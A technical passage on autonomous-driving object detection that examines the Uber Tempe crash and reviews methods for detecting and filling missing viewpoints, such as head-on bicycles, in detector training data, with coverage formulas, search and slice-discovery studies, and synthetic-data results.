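Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB's automation report, Uber said the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. At that point the car was about 80 m away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop even under the old limits.

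If Uber's account is right, the car's sensors had recorded enough information to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian while the car still had plenty of time to stop. The wrong labels after 4.5 seconds therefore came mainly from how the older software processed the data, rather than from poor sensor data.

The simulation can't show which part of the processing was at fault, because Uber had changed several things at once. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, could give pedestrians the goal of crossing between junctions, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber had also changed how the software combined data from different sensors, and the automation report mentions further changes without listing them.

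The correct label is the part of the result most relevant to training data. Something that affected classification must have changed, because better path prediction and earlier braking would not by themselves change the label from "vehicle" to "pedestrian". Uber may have retrained the classifier with more examples of people pushing bicycles, but the correct label could also have come from the new method of combining sensor data, or from removing a rule that tied pedestrians to crosswalks, if there was one.

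Uber's engineers also had six months to study this crash. If they used the recording to train or adjust the new version, its success on that recording would be weak evidence that it could recognise other people pushing bicycles. AlexNet had a similar limit after Alcorn and colleagues trained it on particular 3D models.

To test the training-data hypothesis, engineers would start with the software that was in the car in March 2018. They would count the people pushing bicycles in its training data, add lidar scans of more people doing this, and retrain the classifier, leaving everything else unchanged. If the retrained version consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from several seconds before the impact, while a version retrained on the same number of ordinary pedestrians did not, a coverage gap would be a likely cause of the wrong labels. Running both versions with and without the old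 rule on tracking history would then show how much the wrong labels had contributed to the crash.

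## How can missing views be found?

Developers can look for missing views in the training data or in the errors of a trained detector. Counting labelled angles takes little work and needs no trained detector, but it reveals gaps only in attributes that someone has listed. A detector's errors can reveal gaps in unlisted attributes, but only if the test images include the missing view. If no car has recorded the view, developers have to render it or learn about it from other sources, such as crash records.

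### Counting labelled angles

Many driving datasets give each object a 3D box with a heading. The azimuth also depends on where the object stands, so a program has to calculate it from both:

a = ψ − β − 180°

Here ψ is the object's heading and β is the direction from the sensor to the object, both measured from the direction in which the recording car points. Adding or subtracting full turns brings the azimuth *a* between −180° and 180°, and its sign distinguishes left from right. If a parked car points the same way as the recording car (ψ = 0°) and is straight ahead of it (β = 0°), its azimuth is 180°, a rear view. When the recording car draws level with it (β = 90°), its azimuth is −270°, which is equivalent to 90°, a side view.

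The program then sorts the objects of each class into bins by viewing angle and counts them. Eight bins of 45° are simple to start with, but they are wide enough to hide a gap. The front bin extends 22.5° to either side of head-on, so a thousand bicycles all seen at 15° would fill it. That dataset would have no bicycles within about 10° of head-on, the only range where a profile-shaped box fails on them. Narrower bins around 0° and 180° would reveal the gap.

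If a dataset has only 2D boxes, a pose model (a network that estimates orientation from an image) can supply the angles. Its mistakes can also hide a gap, because such networks often confuse opposite directions, as Tulsiani and Malik found. For example, if a training set has 2,000 rear views of bicycles and no front views, a pose model that reverses 10% of them will label 200 rear views as front views.

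A team that knows the error rate *e* from bicycles with known angles can correct the count. If the model reverses front and rear views equally often, the true number of front views is

F = (f − e(f + r)) / (1 − 2e)

where f and r are the reported numbers of front and rear views. In the example, F = (200 − 0.1 × 2,000) / 0.8 = 0. But a pose model that has rarely trained on front views may reverse those far more often than rear views, which breaks the formula. Someone should therefore look at the images in the emptiest bins, which takes little time because there are few of them.

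### Counting pairs instead of cells

The number of cells soon becomes unmanageable when other attributes matter as well. Suppose a team describes each bicycle by eight azimuth bins, four distance bands, three light levels, three levels of occlusion (how much of the bicycle something else hides) and whether a person is riding or pushing it. That makes

8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 576

cells. Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They often test small combinations of settings, because interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the idea to training data. They define combinatorial coverage as

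CC = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of *t* attribute values and Dₜ is the set of those that appear in the data. For pairs, *t* is 2. The table gives the number of pairs for each two attributes of the bicycles.

| | Distance (4) | Light (3) | Occlusion (3) | Ridden or pushed (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth (8) | 32 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Distance (4) | | 12 | 12 | 8 |
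| Light (3) | | | 9 | 6 |
| Occlusion (3) | | | | 6 |

These add up to 149 pairs. If a dataset contains 134 of them, its pair coverage is 90%, and an engineer can read the 15 missing pairs in a minute. A missing pair such as "front view, night" may not show up in separate totals for angle and light.

However, a dataset can cover every pair and still miss most of the cells. Each bicycle covers ten pairs at once, so 32 well-chosen bicycles are enough to cover all 149 pairs while filling only 6% of the cells. A dataset with full pair coverage could therefore have no pushed bicycles seen from the front at night. Counting triples would reveal this gap, but there are 526 of them. A pair also counts as covered even if only one bicycle has it, so a team may want to set a higher minimum.

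To compare a training set S with objects T recorded on the road, Cody and colleagues use a related measure, set-difference coverage:

SDCC = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The score is the share of the combinations in T that S lacks, so zero is best. If T is a set of road recordings containing 120 pairs and S is a training set that lacks 18 of them, the score is 0.15. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the same measure to labelled and unlabelled images, which can help a team decide what to label next.

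### Does coverage predict errors?

Cody and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 at each of six rotations. They described every image by four attributes: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls in a feature space learned by an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). They counted an image as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values occurred in the training images.

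| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The uncovered images were harder at every rotation, so missing pairs do help to find difficult cases. But at 90° the network was also wrong on 79% of the covered images, which were the majority. None of the four attributes directly recorded the angle of rotation. One of them, the autoencoder's feature space, reflected the angle only roughly, and when the team left that attribute out, coverage did not correlate with error.

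To look for a gap, a developer would check what share of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from training. In the same results, that share stayed between 5% and 10% for all six rotations while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse share, of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily, from 4% to 28%. A low set-difference score is therefore poor evidence that a detector will cope, unless the list of attributes includes those that cause its errors.

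### Why random checks miss rare views

An engineer who suspects that front views of bicycles are rare might look through a random sample of images. If a view makes up a share *p* of the objects, the chance of finding none in *n* independent boxes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a view appears in 1 in 1,000 boxes, a sample of 500 boxes has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 boxes. A team that wants a 95% chance of at least 20 examples needs about 28,000 boxes.

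Video makes the task harder because neighbouring frames show the same object. KITTI's tracking videos have about 47 boxes per car. At that rate, 3,000 different bicycles would have about 140,000 boxes. An engineer would learn much less from frames taken close together on a few long drives than from the same number of unrelated frames.

Checking every image is possible but slow. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) worked with an annotation company to search 423,798 frames from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare classes of objects and scenes. The work took eight months. Annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each image, which then went through at least two reviews. *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, an article by Mostipak from the dataset software company Voxel51, reports that only 9 of the 344,966 frames with public labels contain donkeys. A random sample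 would need roughly 100,000 frames to have a 95% chance of including one of those 9.

### Searching by resemblance

Software can narrow the search by comparing images. A trained network turns each image, or each cropped object, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images usually get similar embeddings. A common measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

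It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

A program can compare each object in a large pool of road recordings with the most similar object in the training set. Engineers then inspect the objects with the least similar matches. Alternatively, the program can group the objects from both sets into clusters and compare each cluster's share of the two sets. A cluster that contains 2% of the bicycles in the recordings but 0.05% of those in the training set is a likely gap, and its images show what is missing.

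Engineers who suspect a gap can search for it directly. They can supply an example image and retrieve similar ones, or they can search by text with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same feature space. An engineer can type "cyclist riding towards the camera" and rank every image by its similarity to the text. Mostipak recommends searching from examples because nobody has to define a label first, and rare arrangements of ordinary objects, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder, seldom have one.

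All these searches depend on whether the embedding records viewpoint. Training a network to recognise bicycles rewards it for giving the same answer from every side. If this made the embedding ignore viewpoint completely, the distance in feature space between a head-on bicycle and the profile views in the training set would be close to zero. In Mostipak's map of KITTI objects, cyclists lie close together, but this shows only that the embedding separates classes. A better check takes bicycles with known angles and measures how often a bicycle and its nearest neighbour fall in the same angle bin. If the bicycles are spread evenly over eight bins and the embedding ignores viewpoint, this will happen only about one time in eight.

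None of the studies discussed here measured how well nearest-neighbour distance finds missing viewpoints. A team could measure this by deliberately creating a gap. One engineer would remove all bicycles within 20° of head-on from the training set, and colleagues who don't know which view is missing would run the search on the full pool. If head-on bicycles dominate the 200 objects with the largest nearest-neighbour distances, the method works for that gap. Repeating the test with other views would give a success rate, but only for the kinds of gaps the engineer thought of.

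### How well search works on driving images

SearchAD evaluates searches by text and by example image. For each class, a model ranks all the test images, and the benchmark scores the ranking by average precision, which is the mean of the precision at the rank of each relevant image. If two test images contain donkeys and the model ranks them first and tenth, the score is (1/1 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.6.

The best model for text searches, NARADIO, compares the text with small patches of a high-resolution image. It scored an average of 14.3% over the 90 classes, while the best score for searches with five example images was 8.3%. The table compares NARADIO with GroundingDINO, an object detector that takes its classes from a text prompt.

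| Text search for | GroundingDINO | NARADIO |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| Fire hydrants | 43.3% | 21.0% |
| Pedestrians with sticks or crutches | 1.1% | 16.6% |
| Donkeys | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 90 classes | 5.3% | 14.3% |

These scores are low but far better than chance. If a class has K relevant images, NARADIO's top K results contain on average about 18% of them. If 100 of the roughly 79,000 test images were relevant, the top 100 results would include about 18 of them, while a random sample of 100 would include about 0.1. An engineer who needs only a few examples to confirm a gap could find them this way, but finding no oncoming bicycles in the top 100 wouldn't show that the pool has none.

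Small objects are the hardest to find. The average score of another model, BLIP2, fell from 13.5% on the largest third of the objects to 1.5% on the smallest third. This matters because a fast car has to detect oncoming cyclists while they are still far away and look small. Embacher and colleagues used the first stage of Faster R-CNN to propose regions of each image and ran BLIP2 on each region, which raised its score for searches with example images from 8.0% to 12.5%. Further training on SearchAD's own labels raised BLIP2's score for text searches from 9.1% to 12.1%.

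SearchAD has no classes for viewpoints. Its closest classes describe combinations of objects or the state an object is in. Pedestrians with sticks or crutches, like people pushing bicycles, are a rare combination of an ordinary person and an ordinary object. Most models had trouble finding cars with open boots, and ranked vehicles with large closed boots highly. NARADIO did much better, with 88% of its first 50 results correct. A text search with a suitable model may therefore find "bicycle seen from the front", but someone would have to test this.

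Speed also limits the choice of model. BLIP2 can calculate its image embeddings in advance and then search the test set in 5.6 seconds, or 0.3 seconds with an index. GroundingDINO has to process every image together with each new prompt, which took more than 20 hours.

### Scoring the detector by slice

A team can measure a trained detector's recall in each bin or pair of attributes to see whether a shortage of training images causes misses. Recall measured on few examples is uncertain. If a detector finds 12 of 20 head-on bicycles, its measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

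Testing many slices also produces false alarms. A team that tests all 149 pairs at the usual 5% level should expect about seven to look significantly worse than the rest by chance, even if the detector is equally good on all of them. The team can retest the suspicious slices on newly collected images before treating them as gaps.

### Letting an algorithm group the errors

Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar errors without a list of attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe one with three steps. It first turns each validation image into an embedding with a model such as CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that the images fall into a fixed number of groups, by maximising

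Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, yᵢ its true class, ŷᵢ the predicted class and *j* a group. Images end up in the same group if they look alike and the model makes the same mistake on them. A larger γ gives the mistakes more weight relative to appearance. In the last step, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the group and picks the phrase closest to the difference. For a group of missed bicycles, the phrase might ideally be "front view".

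Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, and in each case they knew which slice of the data caused errors. Domino found that slice in 36% of the cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, the first phrase Domino chose to describe a rare slice was correct about 35% of the time. The researchers warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security because it misses other failures.

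Missing viewpoints would probably be harder to find than Domino's test cases. In Domino's tests on rare slices, the unusual images made up between 1% and 10% of their class. If only 0.1% of bicycles are seen head-on, a validation set with 5,000 bicycles contains about five of them, too few to form a clear group. Domino also needs a predicted class for each image, and a detector doesn't provide one for a bicycle it misses.

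Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, avoid the second problem by using only the size of the error on each image. Their program links every image to its nearest neighbours in feature space, then gives each image a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

The loss lᵢ is large for images the model handled badly, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is one of image *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum grows when more weight goes to images with large errors, and the second grows when more weight goes to images that resemble one another. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. In tests on known rare slices, 61% of the top ten images belonged to the slice, compared with 53% for Domino. The method works with any model that has a loss, and Yu and colleagues also applied it to an object detector for driving.

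### Methods for detectors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, designed a method specifically for errors on individual objects. A language model first suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model describes objects in some of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further suggestions. The vision-language model then answers yes or no to each suggestion for each object. From its raw scores for the two answers, z_yes and z_no, the method calculates how well the object fits:

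c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Last, the program checks whether errors become more frequent as *c* rises. It sorts the objects with *c* above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a window that slides along the list, and keeps the suggestion if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors on more than 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a set of faces. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices and to 21 more for segmentation (marking an object's exact outline). On average, 73% of the top ten objects the method put in a slice belonged there, compared with 63% for the best competing method.

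Real detectors are probably harder to analyse than those in the benchmark, where the researchers replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined slices. This removed the scattered errors that detectors normally make on other objects. The slope test also has weaknesses. Windows can contain as few as five objects, so the steepest of many slopes may be due to chance. And if a detector missed every head-on bicycle, the error rate among those bicycles would be the same at every value of *c*, so a window containing only them would have a slope of zero.

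In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used an interactive tool to examine 13 slices that the tool had found among a car detector's errors. They recognised one slice as airport scenes and another as streets where cars overlap. One expert wondered whether snow caused errors and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The detector found three of the 11 real cars in the resulting slice, a recall of 27%. Because the sample is so small and the expert had used a slider to choose how many errors to include, the slice suggests a problem with snow but doesn't establish one.

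An algorithm that groups errors into slices will produce a slice with a high error rate even if the detector does well on most similar objects. Suppose it groups 40 missed bicycles, and an engineer notices that all of them face the camera. If the test set contains another 960 head-on bicycles that the detector found, its recall on that view is 96%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work showing that models often do badly on a discovered slice but not on all the examples of the concept it seems to represent. An engineer should therefore collect every head-on bicycle in the test set and calculate recall on all of them.

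### Rendering an object from every angle

Rendering lets a team test views that no camera has recorded. Suppose an engineer takes 20 different 3D models of bicycles, places each at a distance of 40 m in ten road scenes and turns it in steps of 5°. This makes

72 × 20 × 10 = 14,400

images, 200 at each angle. The engineer runs the detector on all of them and plots recall against azimuth. If recall is 95% from the side and drops to 40% within 10° of head-on, the plot shows both where the gap is and how wide it is. Everything except the angle is the same, so differences in distance, lighting or background between views can't explain the drop.

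The rotation steps need to be small. Alcorn and colleagues turned their upright objects in steps of 30°, so at most one tested angle falls within 10° of head-on. The number of different bicycles also matters, because a detector may have trouble with one model's handlebars but not another's. With 20 models, the 200 images at each angle are less informative than photographs of 200 different bicycles.

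A detector may also fail on rendered images for reasons that don't apply to photographs. The team can check this at angles where it has plenty of both kinds of image. If the detector finds 95% of bicycles in photographs taken from the side but only 60% in renderings from the same angle, it's responding to something artificial in the renderings, and the results for rendered views near head-on are hard to trust. Rendering also tests only what the engineer decides to vary. If every 3D dog is standing, testing the detector at different azimuths won't show whether it can find a dog that is lying down.

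### Disagreement between sensors and between frames

A car's own recordings can reveal missed objects before anyone labels them. If lidar finds a solid object on the road and the camera's detector reports nothing there, a program can save the scene for a person to check. Li and colleagues built most of the CODA dataset with a filter of this kind. The filter greatly reduced the amount of data to search, but the result doesn't show how many of the detector's missed objects the filter also missed.

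Successive frames provide a similar check. A detector might miss an oncoming cyclist for two seconds and recognise the bicycle only when it draws level with the car and shows its side. Software can trace the cyclist's path backwards and mark the frames in which the detector should have found the cyclist. The software can also flag an object for review if its label keeps changing, as happened before the Tempe crash.

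Comparing sensors and comparing frames both depend on at least one detection being right. The camera and lidar may both miss a bicycle seen head-on, because that view is rare in the training images and returns few lidar points. If the detector misses a cyclist in every frame, comparing the frames won't expose the error.

### Measuring bias inside the network

In *Bias Detection and Generalization in AI Algorithms on Edge for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Katare, Kourtellis and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the telecoms company Telefónica looked for signs of viewpoint bias in the activity inside neural networks. They trained three image classifiers on Madan and colleagues' rendered cars, with different combinations of car model and viewing angle. They measured each unit's selectivity, as Madan and colleagues had, and used cosine similarity to measure how similar the networks'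 features were for different images.

On unfamiliar combinations, the three networks were between 71.5% and 74.8% accurate. The least accurate network had the highest average similarity, 0.57, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 for the other two. The order of the networks' accuracies could be due to chance, because with 750 test images each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the difference is real, it would fit the idea that a biased network confuses cars because it represents them too similarly.

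Katare and colleagues report that accuracy fell when a fixed number of images covered more combinations. This appears to conflict with earlier work by Madan and colleagues, who found that accuracy on withheld combinations rose. However, Katare and colleagues also describe varying the diversity of the test set, so their networks may have faced harder tests as diversity increased. Their experiments on nuScenes compared day, night and rain and did not vary viewpoint.

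Even if these measures prove reliable, they can't reveal a view that is missing from all the data. For example, a team needs images of head-on bicycles to find out how a unit responds to them. The measures might help explain a failure found by another method.

### Starting from crashes

All the counts above start from a list of attributes, which a team can base on how crashes happen. Hsu (2025) took this approach in *Verification of Vulnerable Road User Pre-Crash Scenarios in Vision-Based Safety Applications* to check a training set for automatic emergency braking. Hsu started from the system's safety requirements, then identified the objects the system must detect and the situations that precede crashes. Hsu tracked the pedestrians in the dataset with open-source software and sorted them into those situations by their paths.

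A total count of pedestrians would not have revealed the gaps in the dataset. It had plenty of pedestrians, but most were on pavements. Fewer were crossing, cutting in or directly ahead, and very few were in the zone close to the front of the car, where a crash is imminent. There were also no images with snow, fog or smoke.

Hsu's assessment is qualitative and doesn't estimate how many missed detections the shortages cause. *PREPER* (Bakker, 2024) provides a public dataset of pre-crash situations for testing the detector itself, along with indicators for scoring its perception in them. Together, the two approaches could show whether a detector also has low recall in situations that are rare in its training data.

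To find missing viewpoints, a team would also work out which side of the road user faces the sensor in each situation. A cyclist crossing the road appears side-on, one riding ahead appears from the rear, and an oncoming one who turns across the car's path appears first from the front and then from the side. Each combination of situation and view becomes a cell that the training set should cover, even if the team's cars have never recorded it.

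A list based on crash records leaves out whatever those records don't describe. If the reports say that a cyclist was crossing but not whether the person was riding or pushing the bicycle, the list won't separate the two cases.

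## How can missing views be filled?

The most dependable way to fill a coverage gap is to add real images of the missing view, showing many different objects. Rendered and generated views can also help, but their measured benefit often shrinks or disappears when the comparison detector is trained for just as long. Reweighting and simple image edits help least because they don't show the missing side of the object.

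### Reweighting the images that exist

Multiplying the loss on rare views by a weight gives those views more influence on training. If front views contribute 17% of the total loss, a weight of 10 raises their share to 67%. Weighting has no effect if the training data contains no front views.

Showing rare images more often has a similar effect. In repeat-factor sampling, a common scheme, the program shows an image

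r = max(1, √(t/f))

times in each pass through the data. Here f is the share of training images that contain the rare category, and t is a threshold that the team chooses. With t = 1% and f = 0.01%, the program shows each rare image ten times. With f = 0 it has no image to repeat.

Developers normally use resampling schemes to balance classes. According to *GA-EIRFS* (2026), cars outnumber bicycles by 41.5 to 1 in nuScenes, and earlier resampling methods use only the number of labels. Those methods would show bicycles more often, but in the same mixture of views. *GA-EIRFS* also accounts for how well lidar captures each class, since a bicycle's box contains an average of 16.9 lidar points and a car's 98.1. But it still uses one average for all views of a class. To change the balance between views, a team would have to treat each view as a separate category.

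Repetition also can't add variety. Showing KITTI's few right-facing cars ten times as often would mostly teach the detector to recognise those particular cars.

Reweighting can work well for a class that is rare but varied. Parallel Domain trained YOLOv3 on image crops around objects, sampled so that each class appeared about equally often. On nuImages, this raised AP for cyclists from 39.5% to 57.2%. AP for cars and pedestrians also rose, so training on crops probably helped in some way besides balancing the classes. On KITTI, however, the same change lowered AP for cyclists from 34.5% to 31.6%.

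### Flipping and rotating images

A horizontal flip changes an object's azimuth from *a* to −*a*. It turns a left-facing car into a right-facing one, so it could make up much of KITTI's shortage of right-facing cars. But flipping leaves a bicycle at 0° unchanged and moves one at 90° to −90°, so a training set with only side views still has only side views.

Flipping is more useful for training a program that generates new views. Such a program learns from pairs of images that show the same vehicle from two directions, but vehicles in driving recordings seldom turn far while in view. Because vehicles are roughly symmetrical, *Drive-1-to-3* (2024) flips one image of each pair to increase the angle between them. If the two views are at 30° and 50°, flipping the first moves it to −30°, and the difference grows from 20° to 80°.

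Rotating a photograph on the page simulates a tilted camera. A program can also simulate a camera that turns left or right, or up or down, without moving from its position. Each pixel moves according to

p′ = K R K⁻¹ p

where p and p′ are the old and new pixel positions, K describes the camera's focal length and image centre, and R is the rotation. The distance to the object doesn't appear in the formula, because the camera still receives light from the same surfaces. *3DRot* (2025) points out that vehicle cameras pitch and roll when a car brakes or drives on a slope, so this kind of augmentation has a use. But only a camera that moves to another position, or an object that turns, can reveal the front of a side-on bicycle.

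Elevation is a partial exception, because Wang and colleagues could approximate the view from a raised camera by treating each person as flat. Unlike the reweighting methods they reviewed, their method needs no images from the new camera position. It helped substantially on surveillance video with strong perspective distortion, but it helped less, and sometimes made results worse, when the distortion was mild.

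Lidar developers often rotate a whole scan around the sensor. This changes an object's heading and its direction from the sensor by the same amount, so the sensor still sees the object from the same azimuth. Rotating a single object in place does change its azimuth, but it leaves points on surfaces the laser could no longer reach and none on the surfaces that now face the laser. *DR.CPO* (2023) addresses this by combining partial scans of several objects into a more complete object, rotating it, and removing the points that would be hidden.

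### Borrowing knowledge from similar objects

A detector for one type of car can borrow knowledge about viewpoints from a detector trained on other cars. *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data* does this with detectors that hold a separate template for each of eight views. A template is a grid of weights on edge directions. The method first trains several detectors on well-covered data and calculates Σ, a table of how strongly each weight varies with every other weight, including weights in other views. It then trains the new detector by minimising its loss on the available examples plus a penalty:

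J(w) = wᵀ(I − λΣ)w

A small example shows how this fills in a missing view. Suppose w₁ is a weight in the side-view template, w₂ is a weight in the front-view template, each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The paper's rule for choosing λ gives 0.5, so the penalty is

J = 0.5w₁² + 0.5w₂² − 0.8w₁w₂

If side-view images set w₁ to 1, the penalty is smallest when w₂ is 0.8. An ordinary penalty, w₁² + w₂², would leave w₂ at zero because the training data has no front views to change it.

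In a test on cars, the researchers removed some views from the new detector's training set and kept a single image of each remaining view. Test images showed cars from all eight directions. AP stayed between 88.1% and 99.7% with up to six views missing and fell to 30.7% when only one view remained. But the detectors used to calculate Σ had been trained on images of cars from every side, so the method transferred existing information about the missing views.

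The researchers then applied the method to KITTI, where each car type lacks some views. They calculated Σ from all the cars together and used it to train a separate detector for each type. The table gives AP for five of the seven types.

| Car type | Without borrowed knowledge | With borrowed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 87.2% | 95.5% |
| Sedan | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Minibus | 41.4% | 59.7% |
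| SUV | 16.4% | 34.5% |
| Convertible | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Average of all seven | 54.1% | 69.5% |

These scores overstate the benefit for driving because they measure whether the detector finds a particular type of car, such as a convertible or a sedan. An autonomous vehicle doesn't need to know a car's type to avoid it. The method raised AP from 86.6% to 90.7% on the simpler task of finding any car, using a version of the detector without separate parts.

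To fill in missing front views of bicycles, a team would need a source that shows bicycles, or something very similar, from that angle. Adding those images to the training set is possible but may use them less well than other methods. The researchers' car detector reached an AP of 87.1% when they trained it on KITTI and a second dataset with good viewpoint coverage, and 90.7% when they used the second dataset only to calculate Σ. Modern networks don't have separate templates for each view, so this method doesn't transfer directly to them, but pretraining on varied photographs probably has a similar effect.

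### Making new views from one photograph

Rematas, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Views of Objects from a Single Image*, turned side-view photographs of cars into views from other directions. They chose 26 photographs from VOC 2007 and spent about two hours fitting a 3D model to each car by hand. Their program then rotated the model and gave each pixel of the new image a weighted average of colours from the photograph:

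f₂(x₂) = Σ c(x₁, x₂)ˢ f₁(x₁) / Σ c(x₁, x₂)ˢ

Here f₁ is the colour at position x₁ in the photograph, and f₂ is the colour at position x₂ in the new view. The weight c is large if the 3D model has a similar surface direction, material and location at the two positions. A higher s makes the result sharper. A front bumper that the photograph doesn't show therefore gets its shape from the 3D model and its colour from the visible side of the car.

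The team added 728 of these views to the training data of a deformable part model, an older kind of detector that compares each object with a few templates. The paper reports nine new views per photograph, but a total of 728 works out to 28 per photograph. The next table gives AP on cars seen from rare viewpoints. "Full set" means the 1,250 real cars in the VOC training data.

| Templates | 26 side views | With new views | Full set | With new views |
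|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.9% | 23.2% | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 30.2% | 52.5% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 32.9% | 51.8% | 53.1% |

The gains that the paper highlights, up to 22.6% with side views and up to 4.8% with the full set, are in percentage points. In relative terms, AP more than tripled with side views and rose by 9% with the full set. Each gain is the largest across three settings. With the full set, the gain was only 1.3 points when the detector used five templates.

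In this test, a viewpoint counts as rare if the car's roof is visible, so the test mainly measures performance on elevated views. It doesn't show how much the new views helped with cars seen from the front at street level. The small gains on the full set are probably a better guide for a driving team, because its dataset will rarely consist of just 26 side views.

A test set of ordinary photographs can hide most of the benefit of filling a gap. On all the VOC test photographs, adding the new views to the full training set changed AP by between −1.5 and +0.2 points. On a separate set of 200 images with more evenly spread viewpoints, it raised AP by about 7 to 9 points. On that set, with three templates, the detector trained on the 26 side views plus the synthesised ones scored 83.0%, compared with 75.4% for the one trained on the 1,250 real cars. On the VOC photographs, the same detector did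 far worse than the one trained on real cars.

Rematas and colleagues also checked how realistic their images were by training detectors on equal sets of 26 cars, all seen from the side. With one template, AP was 15.4% for real cars, 15.0% for cars recoloured by their method and 11.5% for ordinary renderings pasted into the same photographs. They attribute the lower score to the renderings' lack of variety. They didn't match the training set sizes for the new viewpoints, where one detector trained on 26 images and the other on 754.

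### Inserting 3D objects into road scenes

Current methods can place a 3D object in a real driving scene and turn it to any angle. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nuScenes scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs in 3D space and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. A program can then add the blobs of another object and render the scene again. It checks that the object stands on the road, doesn't collide with anything and is visible to the camera. Because the program sets the object's position and angle, it can label them exactly.

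The Qualcomm team used about ten objects per class and compared random orientations with orientations copied from the nearest real object. All three detectors in the table trained for the same number of steps.

| Training data | mAP | Bicycle AP | Average orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 35.8% | 26.9% | 29° |
| Added objects, copied orientation | 36.4% | 30.5% | 27° |
| Added objects, random orientation | 36.4% | 28.0% | 25° |

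Random orientations made the detector better at estimating angles but no better at finding objects overall, and bicycle AP was lower than with copied orientations. New viewpoints may still help. The test images also came from nuScenes, and if they contain few bicycles seen from unusual directions, a detector could find more of those bicycles and its average score would barely improve. The 2.5-point difference for bicycles could also be due to chance.

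The researchers also tried choosing difficult images. For each scene, they generated 16 possible placements and kept the one that gave the detector the largest loss. With the multi-camera detector, this gave an mAP of 36.7%, compared with 37.2% for random placement. A high loss can mean that the view is missing from the training data, but it can also mean that another vehicle hides most of the object, which more training can't fix.

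Tong and colleagues made the vehicle headings in Waymo Open more balanced, though still uneven, by inserting reconstructed vehicles and randomly changing each one's heading. A team that wants to fill a particular gap would do better to choose the angles than to randomize them.

*Asset Harvester* (2026) extracts 3D objects from driving recordings, but reports that recordings rarely show the same object from several sides. It therefore trains its view generator partly on rendered models from other collections. If a car recorded a bicycle only from the side, the front of the extracted model is a guess based on other bicycles, so it may look convincing but have the wrong handlebars.

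*3DArticCyclists* (2024) describes a method for assembling 3D bicycles with movable parts and placing a pedalling person on them. A team could render these cyclists from any direction. People pushing bicycles would need different poses, with both feet on the ground and hands on the handlebars.

### Equal training time

Zeng, Wu and colleagues found that many reported gains from synthetic driving images came from longer training. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), they explain that earlier studies usually trained one detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real images for half as many total passes. Zeng's team gave both detectors the same number of passes. The table compares several generators on nuScenes.

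| Training data | Training length | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | Standard | 34.5% |
| Real images | Double | 38.4% |
| Real and MagicDrive images | Double | 35.4% |
| Real and Panacea images | Double | 37.1% |
| Real and SubjectDrive images | Double | 38.1% |
| Real and Dream4Drive images | Double | 38.7% |

Panacea appears to raise mAP by 2.6 points over standard training, but it lowers mAP by 1.3 points compared with equally long training on real images.

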